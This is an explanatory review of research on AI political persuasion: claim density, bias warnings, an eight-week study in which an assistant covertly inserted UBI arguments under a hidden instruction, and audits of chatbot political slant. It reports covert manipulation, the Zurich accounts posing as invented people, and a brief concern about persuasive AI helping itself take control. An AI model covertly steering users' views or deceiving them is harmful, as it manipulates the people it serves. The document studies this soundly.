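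False claims don't seem to put people off in a single conversation, either. In the contest with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

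### Does the information cause the change?

These correlations don't establish that the information itself persuades people. Telling a chatbot to use facts also changes its tone, the length of its replies and how confident it sounds, and any of these could be responsible. One of the eight instructions also fits the theory badly, because chatbots told to show that other people agree made nearly three times as many claims as those given the basic instruction but were slightly less persuasive. The kind of claim evidently matters, since learning that 60 percent of the public supports a policy gives someone little reason to think the policy will work.

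In the contest with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues tested this more directly by making the AI write like its human opponents. Its replies shrank from 294 words to 55 and took about a minute and a half to arrive instead of appearing almost instantly. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The AI's persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, which put it level with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

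People's ratings of the conversation suggest that the loss of information mattered. Their ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood fell by only 6 to 7 points, and the AI seemed more human. But the restriction changed the length, speed and content of the replies together. An instant, 300-word reply might impress people or leave them no time to think of objections, even if it contained few facts. In an analysis that included both measures, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words, which suggests that length was not the whole explanation.

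The debaters' persuasiveness is harder to explain by the number of claims they made. After coaching, they made 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54 percent, which implies a total of about 4.6. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. But the AI lost 4.2 points when its own claims fell to a third, so if only the number of claims mattered, the debaters should have trailed the slowed AI by several points. They must have been doing something else well, perhaps choosing better arguments or responding more closely to what people said.

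The best evidence that information causes the change comes from *Just the Facts* (2026), which studied conspiracy theories rather than political opinions. An AI tried to talk people out of these theories under several sets of instructions. The version that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments reduced belief by 3.8 points. Another version, which had no instruction to persuade and simply provided relevant facts and counterarguments, reduced it by 11.6 points, about as much as the standard persuasive version.

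This experiment on conspiracy theories comes much closer to removing one element at a time. Removing the facts eliminated most of the effect, while removing the intention to persuade made no detectable difference. But a conspiracy theory is a belief about what happened, so facts bear on it directly. Views on immigration also depend on values, so facts may affect them less. The nearest equivalent for political attitudes is Argyle and colleagues' motivational interview, in which the model was not allowed to introduce new arguments. It was often the weakest of their four approaches and had no clear effect on views of immigration.

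*Just the Facts* also tested a third version, which had to be brief. It used about half as many words as the standard version and a third fewer claims, but was not detectably less persuasive. Perhaps facts add little after the first few good ones. That would also fit the contest with experts, where the logarithm of the number of claims predicted persuasion well. On that scale, going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40.

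So information probably causes much of the change, but a count of claims is a crude measure of it. It is also unclear why more claims make a conversation more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include one that convinces a particular person, or people might take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations. If the last one is right, people are responding to the appearance of evidence, which is closer to manipulation in Simon's sense than to persuasion.

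Newer models seem to use more information without special training. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer chatbot argued about 60 of the British issues used in the Science study and made 2.0 checkable claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the earlier study. The difference in models is the most likely reason, although the two studies weren't designed to be compared.

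### Telling people that the AI is biased

Since people can't easily spot the false claims, researchers have looked for ways to make them more sceptical of the source. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether accusing an AI of political bias, as politicians already do, makes it less persuasive. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of the economists' view and had instructions to remain truthful.

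Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no message. Another quarter read a general notice that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. Republicans were told about progressive websites and academic sources, and Democrats were told about cable news and X. Half of the people given this partisan warning saw a stronger version that also described political donations and statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, next to a photograph of him with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi. All of the information was true, but participants saw only the parts that would bother their side.

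Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a message, and by 0.93 with the milder partisan message. With the stronger one it fell by 0.86, 28 percent less than without a message. The share of people who abandoned the belief dropped from 34 to 22 percent. The general notice made no difference. Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly, as did people with more and less trust in AI.

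In the transcripts, people who had seen the stronger message resisted by writing more and arguing more. DiGiuseppe and Robison found little sign that people had stopped paying attention or brushed the arguments aside.

### A short lesson about AI

A message about partisan bias has to refer to an opposing party. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, instead tested a paragraph that applies to any AI. It tells people that language models make honest mistakes but "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information", that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

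In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political topics, such as gun checks or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The AI usually argued against the person's initial view. People who had read the paragraph moved 1.8 points less in the first experiment and 3.2 points less in the second, although the second result narrowly missed statistical significance. Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would take, but this reduced the movement no more than the general paragraph did.

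Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48 percent, with an interval from 37 to 60 percent. That figure depends on how the results are combined. Warnings reduced persuasion by an average of 2.1 points, and people who saw no warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, so by this calculation the reduction would be about a quarter. The two calculations weight topics differently, so neither fraction is exact.

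Regression to the mean also makes the warnings look weaker than they are. The AI mostly argued against people who started on one side of the scale, and such people tend to answer more moderately the second time even if nothing happens in between. Some of the 8.4-point shift therefore wasn't persuasion, and the warning couldn't have prevented it. The same applies to DiGiuseppe and Robison, who selected people for holding a mistaken belief. Both experiments establish that a warning reduces the shift, but the percentages are rough.

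This general paragraph worked and DiGiuseppe and Robison's general notice did not, probably because the paragraph describes an AI that may be trying to change the reader's mind, whereas the notice describes one that tries to be fair and sometimes fails. People resist a source more when they suspect a motive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* likewise reports that disclosing an AI's intention to persuade makes it less persuasive. Labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't seem to have this effect, according to research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite.

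Knowing a chatbot's motive doesn't fully protect people from being persuaded. Participants in the election experiments knew that the chatbot would try to change their minds, and it still succeeded with some of them.

### Why autocomplete warnings failed

Williams-Ceci and colleagues' warnings about biased writing suggestions had no detectable effect. One explanation is that people can argue with a chatbot but not with a writing suggestion. In a conversation, they can see that the chatbot is trying to persuade them and can object at each turn, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants did. A writing suggestion appears as a continuation of the writer's own sentence, while the writer is busy deciding what to say next.

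The difference may also be partly statistical, because the autocomplete experiment was smaller. DiGiuseppe and Robison needed more than 2,000 people to measure a reduction of about a quarter with moderate precision. Nobody has tried the same warning in both settings. Orchinik and Rand's paragraph would be a good one to test because it mentions selective emphasis, which people checking suggestions one at a time are unlikely to notice.

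Both teams showed participants their warnings just before the AI began to argue, which a campaign trying to persuade people has no reason to do. A school or news organisation could teach the same lesson, but it would have to still be effective days or months later, and neither experiment tested that.

### Warnings and accurate corrections

The evidence so far suggests that warnings make people more resistant to true claims as well as false ones. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot was correcting mistaken beliefs and had been told not to invent evidence, so if the economists are right, the 28 percent reduction was a loss of accurate persuasion. People who saw the stronger message also trusted AI chatbots a little less in general and were less willing to use one again to challenge their opinions.

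Orchinik and Rand's paragraph may do less damage. It lowered general trust in AI by only 0.8 points out of 100, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they tested it only on contested political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and they say its effect on beneficial persuasion still needs study. Even if people's general trust in AI doesn't change, they could still dismiss a particular correction from a chatbot.

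Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving half of the participants the warning, then randomly assigning all participants to a chatbot that argues accurately or one that uses false claims. If the warning reduced both chatbots' influence equally, whether to use it would depend on which kind people are more likely to encounter.

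## How much persuasion happens in ordinary use

Almost all the experiments so far paid people to read or talk about a subject the researchers had picked, but ordinary users pick their own subjects and seldom choose politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They built an assistant, let people use it for whatever they liked, and for eight weeks had it slip arguments about one policy into some users' conversations. The hidden arguments moved opinion about a tenth as far as a single open conversation on the same policy.

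### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

The policy was universal basic income (UBI), regular, unconditional cash payments from the government to everyone. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits into conversations about jobs, money or automation. AI companies also have an interest in it, as a possible response to unemployment caused by AI.

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The study's assistant looked and worked much like ChatGPT or Claude, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. People who already had a favourite assistant could bring over a document describing their preferences. For four weeks the researchers paid participants to do small tasks with the assistant, such as planning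 a trip, so they would get used to it. Average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

In early August 2026, the researchers randomly divided the 3,160 people who were still active into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on UBI. Another 1,106 kept the unmodified assistant. The remaining 632 also kept it, but in the final survey, at the end of the eight weeks, they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The other two groups chatted about autumn in that survey. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

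The hidden instruction allowed the assistant to bring up UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted. If someone asked how to budget after losing a warehouse job, for example, it might answer the question and then add that a guaranteed monthly payment would make such gaps easier to survive. A second model checked the insertions and removed closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

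Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in this group to come across UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and a list of suggested economic topics to its home page, for all three groups. By the end, 60 percent of this group had had at least one conversation that mentioned UBI. The researchers estimate that reaching that share without the new features would have taken another eleven weeks. The assistant mentioned UBI in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

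| | Hidden arguments, eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale (points) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical length of the passages on UBI, per conversation (words) | 54 | 212 |

The effect of the hidden arguments is barely statistically significant on the one-sided test the researchers had registered, with a 95 percent interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069. The shift of 1 percentage point is less certain, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. In seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks, the researchers detected no effect.

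The open conversation had a large effect on participants from the same pool, which rules out unusual stubbornness or fixed opinions on UBI as explanations. Weak models don't explain the result either, because in a test before the launch, one conversation about UBI moved a different sample by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude.

### Correcting for people who saw no argument

Many people in the hidden-argument group never saw an argument about UBI, and counting them lowers the average. Dropping them and comparing the rest with the control group would undo the randomisation, because people who ask an assistant about wages and rent probably differ from people who ask it about recipes, and they may differ in their views on UBI too.

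The standard correction keeps everyone in. Let p be the share of people who saw an argument because of the group they were in, and e the average effect on those people. If the assignment had no effect on anybody else, then

effect of assignment = p × e + (1 − p) × 0

and so e is the effect of assignment divided by p. Here p is 0.51, which gives 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 SD.

The divisor is 0.51 rather than 0.60 because the 60 percent figure includes any mention of UBI, even if the assistant hedged. The 0.51 is the 51-point increase in the share of final-survey respondents who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side.

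The correction depends on two assumptions. The first is that being in the hidden-argument group affected opinions only through these conversations. This may not quite hold, since a hedged mention could also have had some influence. But if every mention counted, the divisor would be about 0.6 and the result 0.06 SD, so this assumption has little effect on the result. The second is that nobody missed an argument because they were in the hidden-argument group. Such cases are probably rare.

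Even after the correction, the effect is only about a fifth as large as in the open conversation. If the rarity of arguments fully explained the gap, the 51% of people who saw one would have moved by 0.36 SD, and the group average would have been about 0.18 SD (0.51 × 0.36). The actual average was less than a fifth of that.

Timing explains some of the remaining gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while a hidden argument might have appeared weeks before the survey. Among people whose conversations offered an opening to bring up UBI in the 24 hours before the survey, the corrected effect was 0.14 SD, about two fifths of the effect of the open conversation. Velez and colleagues selected this group afterwards, based on what its members had chosen to talk about, so the figure is only suggestive.

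Attention probably accounts for most of the rest. Someone in a conversation about UBI has to reply to what they read, and they read four times as many words about it as someone who comes across a sentence on UBI while getting help with a budget.

An earlier test on the same platform supports the same conclusion. In July, the researchers gave the assistant a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, then paid participants to discuss social media with it. This shifted opinion by 0.17 SD compared with a balanced version of the assistant. So a hidden instruction can have a noticeable effect when people spend the conversation on the subject. However, this test covered a different issue, and the researchers hadn't preregistered it.

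Velez and colleagues also compared people by how many openings for a hidden argument their earlier conversations had offered. The top third had 1.9 conversations with a hidden argument on average and the bottom third had 0.8, but the top third were no more persuaded. This is weak evidence, because if every such conversation had the same small effect, the two groups would differ by only about 0.03 SD, too little for this experiment to detect.

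### What users noticed

People who received the hidden arguments rated the assistant 0.13 SD higher than the control group did on "trying to persuade" and 0.12 SD higher on bias. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they trusted it about as much and sent about as many messages. The differences are small and only just significant, but they are larger than the effect on opinion, so a company that tried this would annoy some of its users while changing opinions very little.

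People rated the openly persuasive conversation 1.55 SD higher for persuasive intent than the chat about autumn. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company faces a trade-off, because raising a subject more often or more forcefully makes the attempt to persuade easier to spot, as xAI found when Grok brought up South African politics in unrelated conversations in May 2025.

### Why the real effect could be smaller or larger

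Hidden persuasion was easier in the experiment than it would normally be, because opinions on UBI are weakly held, the researchers paid people to keep talking to the assistant, and they added features to steer conversations toward economics. An assistant would have fewer opportunities to persuade people on other issues. Economic problems came up in 1.8 percent of conversations on the platform and everyday money and work topics in 4.5 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for immigration and 0.04 percent for abortion.

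A determined company could also do more than the researchers, who changed only the system prompt. It could train the model to persuade, which made some models considerably more persuasive in the British experiments, or steer the assistant's web searches toward favourable sources. Participants had only four weeks to get to know the assistant, and some may have been on guard because the consent form had told them they might encounter persuasive material.

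No one knows how long either effect lasts. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first effect was so small. If the open conversation lost two thirds of its effect in a month, as in the American election experiment, about 0.12 SD would remain, still more than three times the effect of the hidden arguments.

### How often people bring up politics

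An assistant has its best chance to influence people when they raise a political question unprompted. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week of September. About 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 percent were about elections or voting. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up 0.01 percent, or roughly 25 conversations. Anthropic produces such figures by having Claude answer fixed questions about each conversation in a sample. Claude misclassifies some conversations, and these errors matter most for the rarest categories.

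Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* puts politics at about half a percent of American conversations in April and May. Most of the difference from Anthropic's 5.75 percent comes from how each defined the category. Free Systems counted a single topic, politics and public records, while Anthropic also included research on public policy and help with government services. Only 3 percent of the political conversations Free Systems counted ended in advice or a recommendation, and nearly half ended in an explanation.

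These shares can be consistent with the Pew survey, in which 8 percent of adults said they were using chatbots for information about the midterms, because a small share of conversations can involve a larger share of people. Participants in the UBI experiment had about 64 conversations each during the eight weeks, and 0.7 percent of them concerned the midterms. That is nearly one such conversation for every two people, although some people surely had several and most had none.

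People also talk to AI about politics more around elections. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimates that a primary raised the political share of conversations by about 20 percent. The general election had a much larger effect. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10 percent of American conversations on Election Day touched on politics and more than 5 percent were about elections or voting, ten times the September share. When someone reads an answer on the day they vote, its effect on their opinion has almost no time to fade.

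Most people still wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide on judicial races and ballot measures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Californian who, faced with 61 candidates for governor, uploaded his ballot and asked Claude which one best matched his values. The largest shift in the election experiments also came from a ballot measure. Assistants are therefore most likely to affect real votes in obscure contests, but nobody has measured whether they do.

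### The cost of reaching voters

A campaign can't rewrite ChatGPT's system prompt, so it has to get voters to talk to its own chatbot. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues, from a 2026 paper on the risks of chatbots to democratic societies, that a campaign would pay $48 to $75 for each voter it won over with a language model, and $100 for each one it won over by traditional means. The text itself costs almost nothing, but these figures include the cost of reaching people, so the saving is modest.

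A lower price per voter helps little if few voters will start a conversation. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that one campaign that used chatbots to text voters in 2026 got replies from 1.7 percent of those it targeted. Of those who replied, 10 to 20 percent stayed engaged for an hour or more.

If a campaign texts 100,000 people, 1,700 reply, and 4 percent of those change their vote, the campaign gains 68 voters. Four percent is the share of participants who changed their answer in the American election experiment. At that rate, the campaign would have to text nearly 15 million people to gain 10,000 voters. The real yield could be better or worse, since people who answer a campaign's texts differ from paid participants, but low response rates limit how far a campaign can expand this method. The UBI experiment also had a low response rate, with fewer than one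 in a thousand of the people invited enrolling even though the researchers offered money.

### The dispute over real-world impact

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as in experiments, its effects should be visible by now, and they aren't. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms. Republicans spent about 90 percent of that, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli also points to OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

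The low response to campaign texts is the best of this evidence, and the election results are much weaker. There is little reason to expect an advertisement to be more persuasive because it was made with AI, since the experiments found that conversations, not AI-made videos, were unusually persuasive. Polls would also have picked up any change of opinion before the pollsters called, so only very late persuasion would show up as a polling error, and it would be hard to distinguish from other causes of error. The five influence operations date from 2024 and used older models, and OpenAI could report only the ones it had caught.

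Tadepalli's explanation for the gap between experiments and reality is that participants volunteer their attention and probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. Participants in the UBI experiment had the same beliefs whether the argument was open or hidden, so of these two factors, only attention can explain why one version worked ten times better than the other. Simon expects several bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion, and considers changing an established view even harder than getting someone's attention. The UBI experiment provides little evidence about that, because few people have established views on UBI.

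Linch (2026) partly agrees in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought. Linch trusts the lack of visible effects more than the experiments and guesses that AI's overall persuasive ability lies between that of an ordinary person and a typical professional. But Linch also thinks experiments may understate what models can do, because ethical rules keep researchers from letting the models lie.

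The main example of AI persuasion outside the laboratory is a covert study on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. Researchers in Zurich had GPT-4o reply to posts from anonymous accounts, and it ranked at about the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. In an OpenAI test, where contractors rated arguments written by the same model, it had reached only about the 78th percentile. Some of the Zurich accounts posed as invented people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The replies apparently persuaded people, but the forum's users had asked for counterarguments, so the accounts did not have to win their attention.

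In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) expects AI to surpass the best human persuaders fairly soon, and argues that such a system could talk people into helping it take control, or leave them with false beliefs when good decisions matter most. The UBI experiment doesn't contradict this, because it tested a restrained instruction given to current models. Whether greater ability would matter in practice depends on whether people give assistants more of their attention, which they may well do if they come to rely on them for daily decisions.

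### Close elections, repetition and familiarity

Very small effects can decide a close vote. Suppose a third of a state's voters use the same assistant, and hidden arguments raise support for a ballot measure among them by 1 percentage point. Support in the whole electorate rises by a third of a point, which changes the gap between yes and no by two thirds of a point, or about 33,000 votes if 5 million are cast. This example assumes the 1-point estimate is correct, but the true effect could be zero.

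Small effects might also add up. If each two-month period adds a shift s, and a fraction k of the existing shift survives to the next period, the total approaches

long-run shift = s / (1 − k)

If s = 0.034 SD and a third of the effect survives, the total levels off at about 0.05 SD. If nine tenths survives, it reaches 0.34 SD, nearly as much as the open conversation. In the social media test, the shift faded from 0.17 SD to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03, no longer statistically significant, after nine. This suggests a total closer to 0.05 SD than to 0.34 SD, but participants in that test had stopped receiving the arguments, and nobody has followed people who receive them for a year.

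People may also become easier to influence as they get to know an assistant. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had access to earlier conversations, another group's had a summary of a long questionnaire the person had filled in, and a third group's was given no information about them.

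Each day, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot, considered it more competent and were more willing to take its advice. Personalisation added little to these increases. After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 SD, although the gap narrowed later. This fits the small benefit of personalisation in the British experiments on political persuasion.

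Akbulut and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, so some of the daily change could come from participants answering the same questions repeatedly. The study also covered only five days of relationship advice, so its results may not apply to years of questions about politics. In the UBI experiment, the hidden arguments had a somewhat larger effect on people who already trusted the assistant (0.060 SD, compared with 0.021 for the rest), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

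A company could try to make up for small effects by tilting its assistant slightly to the left or right on hundreds of subjects at once. Velez and colleagues point out that this would change its answers to many ordinary questions, and that anyone who regularly sends it the same questions could notice.

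## Testing an assistant's answers for political slant

A single answer about rent control reveals very little about an assistant's slant, so auditors ask many questions and compare the answers. This kind of test, called an output audit, requires no access to the company's systems.

An auditor starts by choosing questions, which limit the kinds of slant the audit can find. The auditor then asks the assistant each question several times, because a model may answer differently each time. Next, somebody scores the answers, for instance by whether they contain left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Finally, the auditor compares the scores with a standard. A finding that 60 percent of an assistant's answers lean left is evidence of bias only if the figure for an unbiased assistant would be different, and auditors disagree about what that figure should be.

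Most auditors send their questions through a programming interface, which is faster than typing them into a website. But the interface usually leaves out the provider's system prompt and filters, so these audits often test the language model rather than the assistant people use.

### Political questionnaires

The easiest method is to give a model a questionnaire written for humans. The Political Compass, a popular online test, asks people whether they agree with a list of statements and places them on an economic and a social scale. Maxim Lott's website Tracking AI asks AI models political questions like these every day. Other auditors use voting advice applications, which match voters with parties before an election. Auditors count a model as biased if its answers place it away from the centre of a scale, or closer to some parties than to others.

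Most models score left of centre. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), cited by Timoneda, found that 25 of 26 models fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass. In Denmark, researchers led by Stephanie Brandl gave a newspaper's candidate test to models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families in February and March 2026. All of them scored at the centre or to its left, according to the University of Copenhagen's announcement *Researchers*.

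Questionnaires force a model to choose an answer, which it might not do otherwise. TechSpot corrected a 2023 story about ChatGPT's liberal bias after two computer scientists found that the underlying study had put multiple-choice questions to an outdated model. When tested, GPT-4 refused to answer 84 percent of the time. Users also rarely ask an assistant whether it strongly agrees with a statement. Zilinsky (2026) argues in *Measuring Partisan Bias and Issue Ownership in AI Models* that a chatbot "has neither opinions nor voting rights", and that auditors should study how it helps with tasks people actually bring to it.

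Rewording the statements can also change a model's score. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Sakhawat and colleagues found that phrasing explained less than 2 percent of the variation in their results, while the choice of model explained more than 90 percent. Questionnaires may therefore be better for ranking models than for measuring how far any of them is from neutral.

### Open questions

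To measure perceived slant, Sean Westwood, Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They then showed the anonymised answers in pairs to 10,007 Americans, who judged which way each leaned. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Google's models seemed the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning, according to Stanford's business school. A short instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans.

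When readers from both parties agree, the result is harder to dismiss as partisan irritation. But readers won't penalise an answer for omitting an argument they have never heard, and they may call an accurate answer slanted because they dislike the facts.

The Washington Post reused these questions in June 2026 (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The newspaper told each model to answer in no more than 30 words, and a reporter marked whether the answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. An answer counted as slanted if it gave only one side. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments: 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 70 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50 for Arya (from the right-wing site Gab), 43 for Claude Opus 4.8, 40 for Grok 4.3 and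 7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini gave both sides in all its other answers.

The word limit probably inflated these numbers. Thirty words are barely enough to state two opposing arguments, and an Anthropic spokesperson told the Post that Claude normally has more room for context. The instructions also called the answer an "essay", which may have led the models to argue a case. Google and OpenAI said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Still, all the models had the same limit and Gemini mentioned both sides, so the limit can't explain the differences between them.

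The scoring also has odd consequences. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Only Gemini's answer included an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy, so it counted as balanced. A flat no counted as left-leaning, though many conservatives would presumably give the same answer. And because the reporter recorded only whether each side appeared, an answer with 25 words on one side and five on the other could still count as balanced.

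A Swedish team used more realistic tasks before Sweden's election in autumn 2026. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes how the researchers had versions of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Mistral, GPT and Grok carry out 77 writing tasks, such as analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 issues. They classified each of the 148,000 texts as positive, negative or neutral toward a proposal, then compared it with the parties' positions. A model would have counted as biased if its texts had consistently matched one party. Most models ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, but Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. GPT wrote the most neutral texts, although a GPT model had been the most one-sided in the Post's test.

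### Paired prompts and slanted questions

AI companies also test their own models. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair make the same request from opposite political sides, such as for an essay defending the Democrats' health policy and for one defending the Republicans'. The model fails a pair if one response is clearly better argued, more detailed or more helpful. Each essay can be entirely one-sided, as long as the two are similar in quality.

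The pass rates were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4 Maverick. The small differences among the top models mean little, partly because the models were not tested under the same conditions. Anthropic tested Claude with its system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic says that system prompts can appreciably change the result.

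Two further scores measured how often a model acknowledged the other side and how often it refused. Opus 4.1 mentioned opposing views in 46 percent of responses, more than any other model. Doing so may not be a virtue when the user has asked for a persuasive essay.

OpenAI tests for slant by asking about the same topic in different tones. For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), it wrote about 500 prompts, with five versions for each of 100 topics: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal and emotionally charged conservative. The neutral prompt on the border is about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal prompt includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative prompt includes the claim that the country "is being invaded". The assistant may match the user's tone, but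 its facts, reasoning and coverage should stay the same.

A second model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the assistant's own, covering one side more fully without being asked to, and refusing without a good reason. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Charged liberal prompts led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones.

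OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This is far less bias than the Post found, partly because most of those responses have nothing to do with politics. In the two counts of Claude's American conversations, politics made up about 0.5 percent and 6 percent. If ChatGPT's share is in that range, the bias rate among its political answers could be as high as 2 percent at the low end of the range, or 0.2 percent at the high end. Those rates are still low, and the rest of the gap with the Post's result comes from differences in the questions, models and definitions of bias.

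### Voting advice

Asking an assistant whom to vote for can reveal preferences that don't show in balanced essays, because an assistant that answers has to choose. However, it is hard to know what the right recommendation would have been.

Zilinsky solved this by inventing voters whose statements favour neither party. He asked 12 models whether people who described themselves in various ways should vote for a Democrat or a Republican, and varied the order in which the question named the parties. The models recommended Democrats to voters who were liberal on everything and Republicans to those who were conservative on everything. For voters who said they agreed with neither party, an unbiased model would recommend each party equally often, or recommend neither. The models recommended Democrats to these voters 27.9 percent of the time and Republicans 15.1 percent. Six models leaned Democratic,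 while those from xAI and DeepSeek tended to recommend Republicans.

An assistant can pass a paired-prompt test but fail a test of its voting advice. In an invented example, an auditor asks an assistant for 100 pairs of essays for and against policies such as a higher minimum wage, and in 96 pairs the two essays are equally good. That score of 96 percent would put it among the best models in Anthropic's test. The auditor then has 200 voters tell the assistant that they dislike both parties and ask it how to vote. It recommends Party A to 60 of them, Party B to 30, and neither to 110.

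If the assistant had no preference, each party would get about 45 of the 90 recommendations, with a standard deviation of √(90 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 4.7. Party A's 60 is more than three standard deviations above that, which would almost never happen by chance if the answers are independent. The two results are compatible because each essay prompt told the assistant which side to take, while the voters left the choice to it.

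Brandl's team in Denmark built each fictitious voter from a real candidate's answers to the candidate test. The models recommended three parties disproportionately often: the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance. Some models never ranked the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. A left–right average would partly hide this pattern, because the favoured parties come from both ends of the economic scale. Uneven recommendations don't prove bias by themselves, since several parties may suit the same voter, but each voter in this test has a natural correct answer, which is the candidate's own party.

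Miyazaki and Hall (2026) gave five models 36,300 synthetic voter profiles during Japan's 2026 Lower House election. All five recommended the Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views, although other parties held similar positions. Miyazaki and Hall trace this to the party's website and newspaper, which the models could read freely. A questionnaire about the models' own opinions would have missed this pattern.

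### Errors and sources

Most of the tests so far don't measure whether an answer is true. Forum AI, a startup led by Campbell Brown, a former head of news partnerships at Meta, included accuracy and sources in an audit published in May 2026. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, health care, foreign affairs and other news. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, nearly 36 percent of answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and almost 52 percent of Grok's did. Biased answers from Grok mostly leaned right, and those from the other three leaned left.

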